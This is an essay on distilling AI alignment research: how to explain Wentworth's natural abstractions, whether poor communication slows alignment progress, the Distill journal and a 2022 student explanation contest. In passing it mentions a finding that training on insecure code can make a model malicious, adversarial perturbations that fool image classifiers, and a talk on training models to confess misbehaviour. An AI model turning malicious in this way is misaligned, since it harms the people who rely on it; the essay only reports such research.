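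This version is many times longer than the summary, but its reader can try new cases. A gas at an even temperature passes the test because its parts share that temperature and are otherwise independent. A room with a heater in one corner fails, at least if you want a single temperature for the whole room. The reader may also notice difficulties. Someone on LessWrong asked how the theory could account for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor make three objects, but you can't tell from any one of them that there are three.

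The last version is one sentence for the general public:

> You can tell how fast a wheel is spinning from any part of it, and perhaps our most useful ideas are like that.

People can remember and repeat this sentence, and a few may look for a longer explanation. But readers can't tell from it when the idea fails. It also leaves out mediation, because redundancy is easier to picture.

### The skills, and how far a method can help

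Wentworth lists the skills that he thinks limit the supply of good distillation. A distiller has to come up with intuitive examples while reading or discussing mathematics, extract the core story from an argument, and write and draw clearly. They must also get the ideas from researcher to reader without requiring much effort from either. An independent distiller, who works from published research, must do all this with little help. An adjunct distiller, who regularly writes up the thinking of one researcher or team, also has to produce decent text quickly and often, without too much perfectionism.

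*How to get people to produce more great exposition* is more pessimistic, arguing that almost nobody knows how to produce good explanations reliably and that the skill is hard to learn alone. Wentworth broadly agreed in a reply to the post. A distiller can follow every step below and still write something that helps no one, although the steps should make it easier to notice when this happens.

### Choosing a result and rebuilding it

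A distiller should choose a reader before writing. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of technical safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on Wentworth's subject. A distillation for them would have few readers, and most would already know the material. A better choice might be someone in interpretability who wants to know which parts of a neural network correspond to things in the world. That reader can use the definition but may not care about gears.

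The same researcher's work may need different explanations for different audiences. In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away, and connects it to how science works and to the foundations of language. An interpretability researcher would need a different reason to care about abstraction.

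The result also has to be worth explaining, and somebody else may already have explained it. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum* outlines a course in which participants spend the first week learning to judge a distillation's likely impact before turning to structure and writing. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, told volunteers at a writing event to search for existing drafts on a topic. Those with an entirely new question had to ask first whether it suited the site.

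The distiller then rebuilds the argument without copying the authors' wording. Take the main theorem in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two measurements, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a natural latent, Λ. Bob explains them with some other variable, M, and all we know about M is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. In the exact case the argument has four steps:

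1. Redundancy lets anyone work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
2. Hold M constant. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so the two answers for Λ are independent too.
3. The two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can do that only if neither of them varies.
4. So Λ can't vary while M stays constant, which means that M determines Λ.

Bob's concepts, whatever they are, therefore contain enough information to work out Alice's. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the AI's model of the world contains the person's concepts in some form. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth admitted that he still had no post explaining well why his redundancy result was interesting. One good reason is that it might let us translate between human and AI concepts, and a distillation for interpretability researchers should probably open with that.

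Some good examples almost fit a definition but fail one of its conditions, which shows the reader why that condition is needed. Wentworth and Lorell's definition has two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They illustrate mediation with repeated rolls of a die whose bias is unknown. The rolls are independent once you know the bias, but a single roll tells you very little about the bias, so redundancy fails. They illustrate redundancy with small patches from a picture of a bike. Any patch shows you the colour, but a shadow can run from one patch into the next. The patches therefore aren't independent even when you know the colour, so mediation fails.

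To find the central intuition, a distiller looks for the step on which the rest depends. One commenter on *Call For Distillers* complained that about 90% of a typical written proof is obvious once decoded, while nothing marks the 10% that makes the proof work. In the proof about Alice and Bob, the crucial step is that two independent quantities can't always agree unless neither varies. A distiller might illustrate this with two people who toss separate coins and always get the same result. After enough tosses, you would conclude that both coins have the same face on both sides.

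### How distillers find mistakes and new ideas

Putting numbers into an example can expose a mistake. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, each patch of the gear contains only about a hundred atoms, and Wentworth expects their average motion to give a reasonably precise estimate of the gear's speed. At room temperature, an iron atom typically moves at around 200 metres a second in any given direction. Averaging over 100 atoms cuts the random part to a tenth of that, or 20 metres a second, which is still four times the speed of the rim in the distillation above. A single snapshot of such a patch would therefore give almost no information about the gear's speed, and a distiller who repeated the original figure would have passed on the error. The distillation uses a bigger cube because getting the error down to 1% takes about 16 million atoms. That cube is still far too small to see,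 so the original idea holds.

Other mistakes appear when someone tries to restate a definition. The 2022 post defined redundant information through a procedure called resampling. You throw away one measurement, draw a new value for it based on all the others, and repeat this many times with measurements picked at random. Whatever information survives must have been present elsewhere. In Wentworth's simplest example, a slip of paper records the result of a coin toss. The result survives for ever if the record is always right, but repeated resampling eventually loses it completely if the record is wrong 10% of the time.

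Real measurements rarely match perfectly, so Wentworth assumed an infinite number of them and left the details of the limit to a future mathematician. Summarising the post in its comments led one reader to turn this vague gap into a specific question. The reader pointed out that with infinitely many measurements, the surviving information might often be infinite too, so there would be no reason to expect a small summary. The reader added that Wentworth had not shown that a small summary exists in any realistic setting.

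Reworking an old result can also lead to a new one. Wentworth had earlier proved the Telephone Theorem, about which information survives as it passes through many layers of a system. He noticed that the theorem depended on redundancy, then devised the resampling procedure, and later arrived at the simple intuition about pencils. The new version also no longer needs a different summary for each way of dividing a system into layers. The post presents the intuition first, which is the right order for a reader but misleading about how he found the result.

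### Questioning the author and testing the draft

In an interview, the author can answer questions that the text leaves open. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, covers why anybody should care about natural abstractions, which human abstractions might be unnatural, and where probabilities come from in a deterministic universe. The question about probabilities had puzzled a reader of the redundancy post. Resampling needs probabilities, and if they exist only in an observer's head, different observers might form different abstractions, which would undermine the claim that the abstractions are natural.

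Useful questions tend to be concrete, such as which example the author had in mind or what would go wrong without a particular assumption. In 2023, three researchers published a long explanation and critique of Wentworth's theory. They confirmed their understanding with him in person, showed him a draft, and kept their account of his views separate from their own opinions.

An author is a poor judge of whether a draft is clear, however, because he already understands the idea. Wentworth has said that the audience for distillations of his work is everyone except him. Another LessWrong user recommended sitting next to someone from the target audience, or joining them on a video call, and asking them to think aloud as they read, to see what works and what doesn't. If the reader of the gear example asks why the jitter cancels out, the draft needs a sentence on averages. If they skip the second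 paragraph, it may be too long. The writer should resist explaining, since later readers won't have that help.

Readers can also finish a text wrongly believing they understood it. In his reply to *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, Wentworth suggests guarding against this by having them use what they think they understood. For example, a distiller could ask a test reader whether a heated room has a natural latent, and why. A correct answer is much stronger evidence of understanding than the reader saying the text was really clear.

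None of this shows whether a clear explanation is true. A commenter on the same post warned that writers who get the subject wrong are likely to produce popular but misleading explanations. Writers who understand the subject but explain it poorly produce texts that experts admire and beginners can't follow. So a draft needs an expert to check it as well as a beginner to try it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, grant, argues that someone new to the field can still write a useful distillation if a senior researcher looks for errors, which takes far less of the researcher's time than writing it would.

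Lost caveats are especially easy to miss, because every remaining sentence may be true. Wentworth's post discusses the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Wentworth wrote that this was "now basically proven", assuming that his proofs held up and that the loopholes weren't critical. In the next sentence he conceded that he hadn't yet dealt with the summary's "dimension", or size. A distiller short of space might keep "basically proven" and cut the concession, although the whole point of the claim was that the summary is small. The 2023 critique objected to "basically proven", and Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and claimed too much.

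One precaution is to list the original's conditions before writing and check the finished draft against the list. For *Natural Latents*, the list would include these:

- Alice and Bob must agree in their predictions of the measurements.
- They must also agree on how to divide the world into separate measurements.
- Some sets of measurements have no natural latent at all.
- Bob's concepts may contain Alice's in a form that is very hard to extract, because the theorem concerns only whether the information is there.

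The gear example covers only the third of the four conditions, using the cup of tea. That is acceptable for a reader who only wants to know what a natural latent is, but someone who plans to look for human concepts inside a neural network needs all four.

### Credit, dates and updates

Distillers may be accused of plagiarism. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* rewrote a chapter from a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, expanded the examples, changed the structure slightly, and credited the original author. When the commenter described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it plagiarism and said that anyone considering it was unfit for graduate school. Some had thought the commenter planned to publish it in a journal, but most still objected after the commenter explained that it was for a blog. The commenter concluded that distillers should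 be extremely careful and consider keeping their work private.

Another commenter thought this was very unlikely to cause trouble, because academics generally like it when people try to understand their work, and a sentence at the top with a link would nearly always be enough. One hostile Reddit thread is weak evidence about academics in general, and even weaker evidence about alignment, where researchers such as Wentworth publicly ask for distillations. But the critics had some reason for concern, because a text that paraphrases a single source point by point can look like copying even with a citation.

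A distiller can reduce the risk by naming and linking to the original at the start, asking its author before publishing, and marking which examples and arguments are new. These steps also help readers attribute errors to the right person. For example, if the 60-nanometre cube is the wrong size, readers should know that the figure isn't Wentworth's.

A distillation also needs a date, because the research it explains may change. Wentworth defined redundant information by resampling in early 2022, had moved to an approach based on "minimal latents" by that December, and published the two-condition version with Lorell in 2025. The 2025 definition allows for small errors and works with as few as two measurements, so it avoids the infinite limit that troubled readers of the first version. Someone who learnt the theory from a careful explanation of resampling would have the right intuition but an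 outdated definition, and a note at the top stating which version the text explains would warn them. Distill went further with *Research Debt* by giving readers a public record of every change since publication and a place to report mistakes.

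## The argument that communication is a bottleneck

Wentworth began *Call For Distillers* by calling many technical alignment researchers bad to mediocre at writing up their work for other people. Five years earlier, Olah and Carter had made a similar complaint about research in general. Neither text spells out every step from poor explanations to slow progress, but together with the replies to them they contain an argument with five premises:

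1. Much alignment work is hard to understand as published.
2. Its readers together spend more effort on understanding it than a good explanation would cost.
3. The authors are often not the best people to write that explanation.
4. Enough other people can write it well.
5. Better understanding leads to better or faster research.

If all five premises are true, the field would gain from more distillation. But they don't show that communication is the bottleneck, because the gain might be modest, and more mentoring or computing power might raise the field's output more.

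### Three claims that share the word "bottleneck"

People who call communication a bottleneck may have any of three problems in mind:

- Researchers can't absorb one another's results quickly enough to use them.
- Capable newcomers take too long to reach the point where they can contribute, or give up on the way.
- Voters and officials don't understand the risks well enough to act on them.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. For example, the people MATS Research interviewed thought communication skills mattered enormously in governance jobs, which consist largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. That supports the claim about officials, but not the claim that interpretability researchers struggle to understand their colleagues' papers.

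With about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, confusing papers are clearly not keeping all newcomers out. They could still delay each newcomer by months, or drive away people who would have done better work than those who stayed, and neither effect would show up in a count of fellows.

One explainer can serve several audiences. Wentworth's example of an independent distiller is Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about technical results and arguments. Wentworth had a less general audience in mind, but he says the videos have been useful to people in the field. But the five premises are about researchers and newcomers. The case for informing the public needs different premises, because a voter can support a law without following the research behind it.

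### How hard the work is to understand

The evidence that alignment work is hard to understand is mostly personal testimony. One alignment researcher wrote on LessWrong that it took "ages" to work out a response to a colleague's posts on myopia, which roughly means designing an AI to care only about the immediate future. If the researcher had known which insight the posts depended on, the reason for disagreeing would have been immediately obvious. A sentence or two stating that insight might have saved most of the time.

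Sometimes the reader is partly at fault. Another LessWrong user complained about people who repeated the opposite of what they had just heard or read, and wished they would check their interpretations more carefully. But the user also found that some of the original phrasing was badly misleading when people said what they actually thought. Rewriting it took weeks of conversations and feedback.

These stories can't establish how common the problem is, because people who understood a paper easily have no reason to post about it. A lack of complaints wouldn't prove that papers are clear, either. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argue that researchers take mediocre explanations for granted and treat excellent ones as one-off miracles. A better test would be to give a random sample of recent papers to researchers in neighbouring areas, time them, and ask questions that require them to use the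 result. The results would probably vary widely between papers. The finding that training on insecure code can make a model malicious is easy to grasp, but many readers have given up on infra-Bayesianism.

### When an explanation pays for itself

Olah and Carter describe the trade-off between explaining and understanding with a simple formula. Explaining an idea costs *a*, however many people read the explanation. Understanding it costs *b* for each of *N* readers. The total is therefore:

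*a + bN*

When *N* is large, even a small cut in *b* can justify a lot of extra work on *a*. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total.

Most alignment papers have far fewer readers, so the numbers matter more. In an invented example, a paper takes 20 hours to write up, and each reader needs 6 hours to understand it. Somebody then spends 60 hours writing a distillation that takes each reader 2 hours.

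| Readers | Hours with the paper alone (20 + 6N) | Hours with the distillation as well (80 + 2N) | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 15 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 100 | 620 | 280 | 340 |

The distillation saves each reader 4 hours, so it takes 15 readers to recover the 60 hours spent writing it. With 10 readers there is a net loss of 20 hours, and with 100 there is a net saving of 340. Careful work can reasonably take 60 hours. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that 50 hours of senior time for each draft at Distill sounded "insane", but believed the journal's staff when they said it was necessary.

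By this estimate, the premise about readers' effort is true of only some alignment research. A result that matters to every safety team at an AI company will easily have 15 readers. So few researchers work on Wentworth's subject that a distillation of it would be worth the time only if it attracted people from other areas.

The example also assumes that the distillation replaces the paper. Someone who wants to build on the result will usually need to read both. If reading the distillation first cuts the time needed for the paper to 3 hours, that person spends 5 hours in total instead of 6, and the break-even point rises from 15 readers to 60. A distillation that helps people decide which papers to skip may therefore save more time than one that prepares them to read a particular paper.

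The number of readers needed to break even also depends on how much each person's time is worth. If the distiller's time is worth half as much as a reader's, 8 readers are enough. If a senior researcher writes the distillation and their time is worth three times as much as a reader's, it takes 45.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts time as saved when a reader gives up. Someone who would have abandoned the paper after an hour may instead spend two hours on the distillation and understand the idea. This raises the total hours, but it could be the most valuable thing the distillation does. Hours are a poor measure of an explanation's value when people would otherwise never learn the idea.

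Olah and Carter also apply the formula to a group whose members all try to understand one another. Each person writes one explanation and reads everyone else's, so each person's reading grows with the group while their writing stays the same. At some size, people can't keep up and specialise. Someone with 200 hours a year for reading could understand 33 papers at 6 hours each, or 100 papers at 2 hours each. Olah and Carter conclude that how researchers divide their effort between explaining and understanding limits how large a field can grow before it fragments.

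Distillation could make alignment researchers less narrow, but they still couldn't read everything. The 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted at conferences in 2025 would take nearly four working years to read at 6 hours each, and more than one year at 2 hours each. Distilling all of them at 60 hours each would occupy about 38 people full time for a year, and many of the papers wouldn't have enough readers to justify the work.

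### Whether authors should do the explaining

Wentworth's main evidence that authors shouldn't always explain their own work comes from his post on abstractions as redundant information. He published it about two months after working out the rough mathematics because explaining it decently took a lot of work, and even then he didn't think the explanation was very good. An adjunct distiller, working alongside him, might have written the post while he moved on to the next problem.

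This is one researcher's account of one post, and he doesn't say how many hours he spent on it. A distiller wouldn't have saved him all of that time, since he would have had to explain the idea and check the draft. But even a distiller who writes more slowly than Wentworth might be the better choice if Wentworth could produce another good result in the time he saves.

Authors also have weak incentives to explain things well. Olah and Carter acknowledge that some researchers want their work to look difficult or don't want competitors to catch up, but in their experience most good researchers just find that distilling isn't worth the time it takes from getting new results. This is a reason to doubt authors' willingness to write good explanations rather than their ability. A funder who accepted it might try paying authors to spend longer on their papers before recruiting anyone else.

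One reader of Wentworth's post doubted that anyone could come up with useful mathematics without examples and an intuitive story in mind. If that's right, authors often already have what a distiller would struggle to reconstruct, and they could write it down with little extra work. Suppose that 10 more hours from the author would cut each reader's time from 6 hours to 5. After 10 readers, the time saved would equal the time the author spent, and no distiller would have to learn the result first.

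A mathematician who replied to Wentworth was sceptical about expecting less explanation from researchers. The mathematician works in two fields. Arithmetic geometers, who study whole-number and fractional solutions to equations, expect authors to explain themselves thoroughly, while poor and incomplete explanations are standard in enumerative geometry, which counts the shapes that meet certain conditions. The mathematician admitted that the lower standard sometimes lets enumerative geometers move faster.

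Relieving authors of the duty to explain might lower standards. Writing an explanation is partly a check on the idea, and Olah and Carter note that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. An author who hands over the writing may miss a gap that writing would have made obvious, and the distiller may miss it too. One commenter assumed that distillers should start only once people have some confidence in the original claims. In that case, the author and the distiller might each rely on the other to have checked them.

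Lower standards would also affect papers that no distiller rewrites. If writing less carefully saved each author 5 hours but meant every reader needed an extra hour, it would waste time overall for any undistilled paper with more than 5 readers. Most papers would probably remain undistilled, so the losses could exceed the gains.

The objection is weaker against adjunct distillers, because an author who works with one still has to explain the idea to somebody. Wentworth thinks an adjunct distiller could speed up the research by supplying good examples and intuitions during the work. An independent distiller usually starts after publication, when any mistake is already public. The comparison between the two kinds of geometry is only suggestive, because it rests on one person's impression and the subjects differ in other ways. It would make sense to keep expecting authors to give the motivation,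 the assumptions and at least one example, and to have distillers write the versions for other audiences.

### Whether enough other people can do it well

Olah and Carter say that a field can't hand distillation to "less skilled non-experts", because refining an idea takes as much creativity and deep understanding as discovering it. They also rule out having one person write a textbook, since nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch. They think a field needs many distillers, all of them people who could do research.

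A commenter on Wentworth's post tentatively disagreed and thought that a relatively large group of people want to become alignment researchers but wouldn't be very effective at it, and that many of them might do more good as distillers. Another commenter suggested hiring technical writers, who explain engineering or medicine for a living, often without much formal training in the subject. Some technical writers specialise in mathematics.

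This argument has some merit, because research and distillation don't require exactly the same abilities. Someone who is poor at choosing research questions may be very good at noticing where a reader will get lost. But both jobs require understanding the result, and non-experts are most likely to fail at that. One would-be distiller, who had mostly written biographies for Wikipedia and was weak at mathematics, expected to need either enough time to learn the mathematics in depth or a close collaboration with someone who already knew it. Using a writer like that takes some of an expert's time.

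An alignment researcher on LessWrong doubted that asking newcomers to distil research is a good idea, because a good distillation requires a deep understanding of the problem and the research around it. Without that, a newcomer can write a decent summary at best. They might correctly explain how a proof works, for example, without knowing that most of the field rejects one of its assumptions.

Even if plenty of people could do the work, they may prefer to do something else. grant argues that the skills of a good distiller and a good researcher are so similar that most people who have them choose research, which offers more status and, in their view, more impact. The field would then have to give up some research for each good distillation. That might be worthwhile, but it is much less attractive than using talent that would otherwise go unused.

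Experience since 2022 partly supports the pessimists. A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* wrote that a wave of distillation projects followed it. The reviewer thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and had come to recoil slightly from posts with "distillation" in the title. An alignment researcher who had written several distillations said that most he had seen, including many of his own, were useful exercises for the writer but useless to most other people. Wentworth later conceded that his post had not addressed the main obstacle to getting more good distillations.

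The reviewer blames inexperience, since most of the writers were explaining a result in order to learn it. Few had become the dedicated distillers Wentworth had asked for, so their work is poor evidence of what someone could do after two years of full-time practice.

An experiment could settle much of this. The organizers would commission three explanations of each of 20 recent results, one by the author, one by another researcher in the area, and one by a skilled explainer with no research record. All the writers would get the same number of hours, and the organizers would record how much help the explainers needed from experts. Readers who didn't know who wrote which version would then try to solve a problem using the result, and specialists would count the errors in each explanation.

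Olah and Carter would be wrong about non-experts if readers of the non-researchers' versions did about as well as the other readers and the specialists found few serious errors. They would be right in practice, though, if correcting those versions took experts nearly as much time as writing their own. A discussion of *Distillation and research debt*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a study with a partly similar design. Experts judged 30 papers by economics PhD students, each in its original form and after an editor had improved the language. The study held the content constant, as a test of distillers should, but experts' opinions of a paper can't show whether a beginner would understand it.

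The experiment wouldn't show how many capable non-researchers there are. To find out, a funder could advertise a few well-paid distilling jobs, give every applicant the same trial task, and count how many produced something readers could use.

### From better understanding to better research

*The benefits of distillation in research*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain how clearer writing would speed up discovery. A researcher who is stuck looks for a similar problem that someone else has worked on and tries that person's way of thinking about it. In the post's hypothetical example, a researcher in infra-Bayesianism borrows from work on eliciting latent knowledge, which is about getting an AI to report what it really knows. Only one of the seven perspectives the researcher finds there helps.

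If each perspective took 6 hours to learn, and the useful one was equally likely to come anywhere in the order, the researcher would spend 24 hours on average finding it. At 2 hours each, the search would take 8 hours on average. A researcher with only a day to search would then be far more likely to succeed. According to the post, researchers would also duplicate less of one another's work, and newcomers would be ready to do research sooner.

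This mechanism is plausible, but the post has no measurements of how much faster research would go. It gives a probability distribution for the speed-up, in which the author has only "shallow confidence". The account also works best when the useful idea already exists in another part of the field. If all seven perspectives fail, learning them faster only helps the researcher find that out sooner.

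People may also understand an argument without acting on it. In a bitter LessWrong exchange about the state of the field, one participant claimed to have explained several major alignment obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, nearly all of whom then did work that the obstacles would defeat. The participant thought most alignment researchers don't understand these obstacles. Someone else replied that researchers in the criticized areas, such as interpretability, understood one of the main problems very well and were thinking hard about how to solve it.

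If the reply is correct, these researchers disagree about what to work on, and a better explanation wouldn't lead them to work on something else. If the first participant is correct, repeatedly explaining the obstacles in person has mostly failed. Those explanations may have been bad, and at one point the other side asked the critic to state the objection more directly and say what they would do instead. But it's hard to be confident that a well-written page would succeed where so many conversations had not.

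### Rival accounts of what limits progress

A shortage of good research ideas could be the bottleneck instead. MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, who quickly run experiments on an established agenda, and Connectors, who create new approaches. Amplifiers help other people's research along and turn technical work into action. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on interviews with people across the field. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. No kind of organisation put Connectors first, and for independent research the report found a preference for work on a few promising directions over many speculative new ones.

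In late 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. MATS Research adds that training people to set new agendas may already be worth more to the field than training people to follow existing ones. Employers naturally want staff who will work on their existing agendas, so their answers probably understate the need for new ideas. Distillation would help with a shortage of ideas only if it led readers to think of new ones.

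A shortage of mentors is another possible bottleneck. This explanation has the most support from employers, because MATS Research found a shortage of senior supervisors. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that fellowships lack suitable applicants, or are reluctant to lower their standards, more than that they lack mentors.

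Written explanations can replace a small part of a mentor's job. If ten fellows would each have asked the same question, and it takes an hour to answer, a good written answer saves the mentor most of a day. But a fellow can't learn from it that their own project is unlikely to produce results. MATS Research makes a similar point about policy work, where people learn how institutions behave mainly by working in them.

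How far computing power limits research depends on the project. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd discusses which kinds of research require access to the most capable models. Wentworth's theorems need hardly any computing power, while a team testing a training method on a very large model can't start without it. An explanation could help that team avoid repeating somebody else's failed experiment, but the team would still need computing power to run its own. Some knowledge is also unavailable to outside distillers. MATS Research notes that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can study the work of building safety measures into them.

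The last account is that alignment mainly needs time. One researcher has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to pursue a new direction, so their work doesn't add to anyone else's. As an example, the researcher says there is no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists. On this view, much of the work has to happen in sequence, and hiring more people can't speed it up much.

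Poor communication might be part of the reason. Olah and Carter predict that a field will fragment in this way when its members find one another's ideas too hard to follow, and good distillations could then help researchers combine their work. But if Yudkowsky and Christiano start from incompatible assumptions, a clear explanation would show readers why the two programmes don't fit together without bringing the programmes any closer.

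Some AI developers hope to escape the shortage of time by automating alignment research. The strongest version of this plan assumes that the capability of AI systems limits alignment research, so progress will speed up as the systems improve. Some forecasters have inferred from this that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes this version of the plan, arguing that structural barriers would remain even with more capable systems. If the forecasters were right, people would have very little time to understand a great many results, and the case for good explanations would be much stronger.

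Different teams may well have different bottlenecks. A funder could look for them by offering each team the same sum to spend on a senior researcher, computing power or a distiller, and seeing what it chose. But teams would probably choose the distiller too rarely, because most of the benefit would go to readers outside the team. The same bias affects interviews with employers, who report what their own organisations lack. To find out whether the field needs more distillation, a funder would also have to ask people who tried to use a team's work and gave up.

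## Attempts to recruit and support distillers

Olah and Carter launched a journal for clear explanations five years before Wentworth asked for distillers. Since then, organisers have also tried prizes, a student contest, a course, fellowships and a website that depends on volunteers. They have generally found it easier to get people to write one distillation than to take up distilling as a job.

### The journal Distill

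Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* while both worked at Google Brain, and their partners included OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. They said that science needs notations, analogies and explanations as well as new results. According to Distill (2021), the founders believed that researchers made too few interactive articles and visualisations because nobody saw them as real scientific publications. They thought a peer-reviewed journal would let authors earn ordinary academic credit for them.

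Distill covered machine learning in general and accepted new research as well as explanations of existing research. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said it was never really about distillation as alignment researchers use the term, because it focused on high-quality presentation. But its editors ran into problems that a journal of alignment distillations would probably have too.

Distill required every article to advance the research community's discussion, communicate outstandingly well and report its results honestly. Reviewers used a Distill worksheet to score a paper's structure, writing style, diagrams and readability, given the difficulty of its topic, from 1 to 5. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review took another one to three months. If a reader reported a significant problem after publication and the author didn't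 deal with it, the journal could note the problem in the article's margin.

Distill (2018) reported that the journal had attracted over a million readers in little more than a year and averaged 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal with only 12 papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones. Writing for Distill could also help an author's own research. Gabriel Goh, for example, found gaps in his thinking while building interactive diagrams to explain momentum, a technique for training models faster.

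Distill told authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours of work. Sam Greydanus, in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), describes rereading a textbook, working at a whiteboard for long periods, and deleting his whole draft a couple of times. He found the process frustrating and painful but thought it made him a better researcher.

Few researchers had the design skills for such articles, so the editors taught them. This took 20 to 80 hours per article, or 240 to 960 hours for 12 articles. The editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs. In 2018 they dropped their promise to mentor authors, but three years later every article still required significant work from them.

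Mentoring also conflicted with judging articles. An editor who had helped an author for weeks might then have to reject the article. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, which would have been fair but would have kept the editors from judging the article independently. Critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, and the editors held back several that they thought readers would value.

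In July 2021 Distill's editors, several of whom had burnt out, announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. They no longer believed the theory behind the journal, having concluded that open-minded institutions would take a good interactive article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones would ignore it even in a journal. They thought the main obstacles to producing such articles were the effort required and the rare combination of scientific and design skill. They advised most authors to publish on their own websites instead.

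Distill's editors had little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own project, so their account is credible. But Distill never had paid editors, so its closure is much weaker evidence against a journal with paid editors. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Distill had needed at least two people working on it full time.

Distill's founders also helped set up a separate prize for clear explanations. Distill planned to award $10,000 prizes every year from an endowment of $125,000. Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 of this through its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. The first round attracted 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that the organisers had no good way to evaluate. They had hoped to choose winners by the end of February 2018 but still hadn't by August, which they blamed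 partly on their own perfectionism. Distill's description of the prize doesn't list any winners.

A prize like this is also a poor substitute for wages. If the organisers had given one award, the average payment per submission would have been about $170. For an article that took 100 hours, that would be less than $2 an hour.

### The 2022 student contest

Wentworth's post inspired a contest with smaller prizes and much less experienced writers. In spring 2022, an effective altruism group at UC Berkeley opened it to university students anywhere. In *Calling for Student Submissions*, the organiser listed three aims: to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment, to involve those already interested, and "potentially" to produce useful distillations.

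Entrants chose a difficult piece of alignment research, usually from a suggested list, and explained all or part of it more clearly. They also had to add a new example or application, and could propose their own solution to the problem.

The interest form drew 165 people. After removing duplicates and revised versions, the organiser had 48 submissions from 26 universities. Five judges, all working in alignment, shared the marking, and two of them scored each submission. The rubric covered:

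- depth of understanding
- clarity of presentation
- concision, taking length into account
- originality of insight
- accessibility
- an "X-factor", for which judges could add as many points as they liked to reward a quality the other criteria missed
- a subjective rating from 1 to 10, for which judges ignored the rubric

The original announcement had also promised to score rigour, but the organiser's later account of the rubric doesn't mention it.

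To correct for harsh or generous marking, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Both judges rated 19 submissions above average. The organiser ranked these by each judge's adjusted scores and added the two ranks together, and the submissions with the lowest totals won. The organiser also looked at submissions that only one judge had rated above average. One of these had a high enough average score to earn a prize and received $500. The judges' apparent disagreement about it later turned out to be an error in the record of scores.

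This method was reasonable for a small contest, but it depended on every judge receiving an equally good batch. Each judge marked about 19 submissions on average, so a good entry could lose if its batch contained several better ones.

The organiser awarded 17 prizes and three honourable mentions. There was one first prize, one second prize, six prizes of $500 and nine of $250, for a total of $9,000 if the top two are counted at their advertised values of $2,500 and $1,250. The organiser estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and others spent about 70 more on advertising, fundraising and judging. The total was 130 to 150 hours, or about three hours per submission.

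### Did it produce useful explanations?

First prize went to Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains some of Wentworth's work. A selection theorem describes some likely traits of the agents that survive when an environment keeps some and eliminates others. Khoja's examples are an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and traders who go bankrupt or prosper. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of universal adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel almost any picture they are added to.

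When the contest opened, a reader worried that a distillation might look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. Choosing judges who worked in alignment reduced that risk but did not remove it. Before the results came out, a reader of Khoja's entry suggested that he had misread a quotation about two agents, one of which has a goal that depends on the state of the world. Khoja thanked the reader and promised to correct the entry after the results.

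The judges also knew the field already, so they had to guess what a beginner would find clear. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the distillations helpful, as did a couple of other readers. That is encouraging, but the organiser didn't report how many people read the submissions or whether any researcher used one.

There is better evidence that the contest found promising people. The organiser asked Wentworth about the winner, Khoja, whom he judged to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, the research programme now called MATS. Other people asked for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. Most of the five entrants from Berkeley had never dealt with the local group, and one of the five won $500.

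### What the winners did next

At least four of the eight people who won $500 or more now work in AI safety:

- Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Khoja*.
- Wu joined OpenAI's alignment team after working at the Alignment Research Center and leading Harvard's AI safety student group. Caltech's *Teaching LLMs to Confess* advertises a talk he gave in February 2026 on training a model to report its own misbehaviour. MATS now lists him as a mentor.
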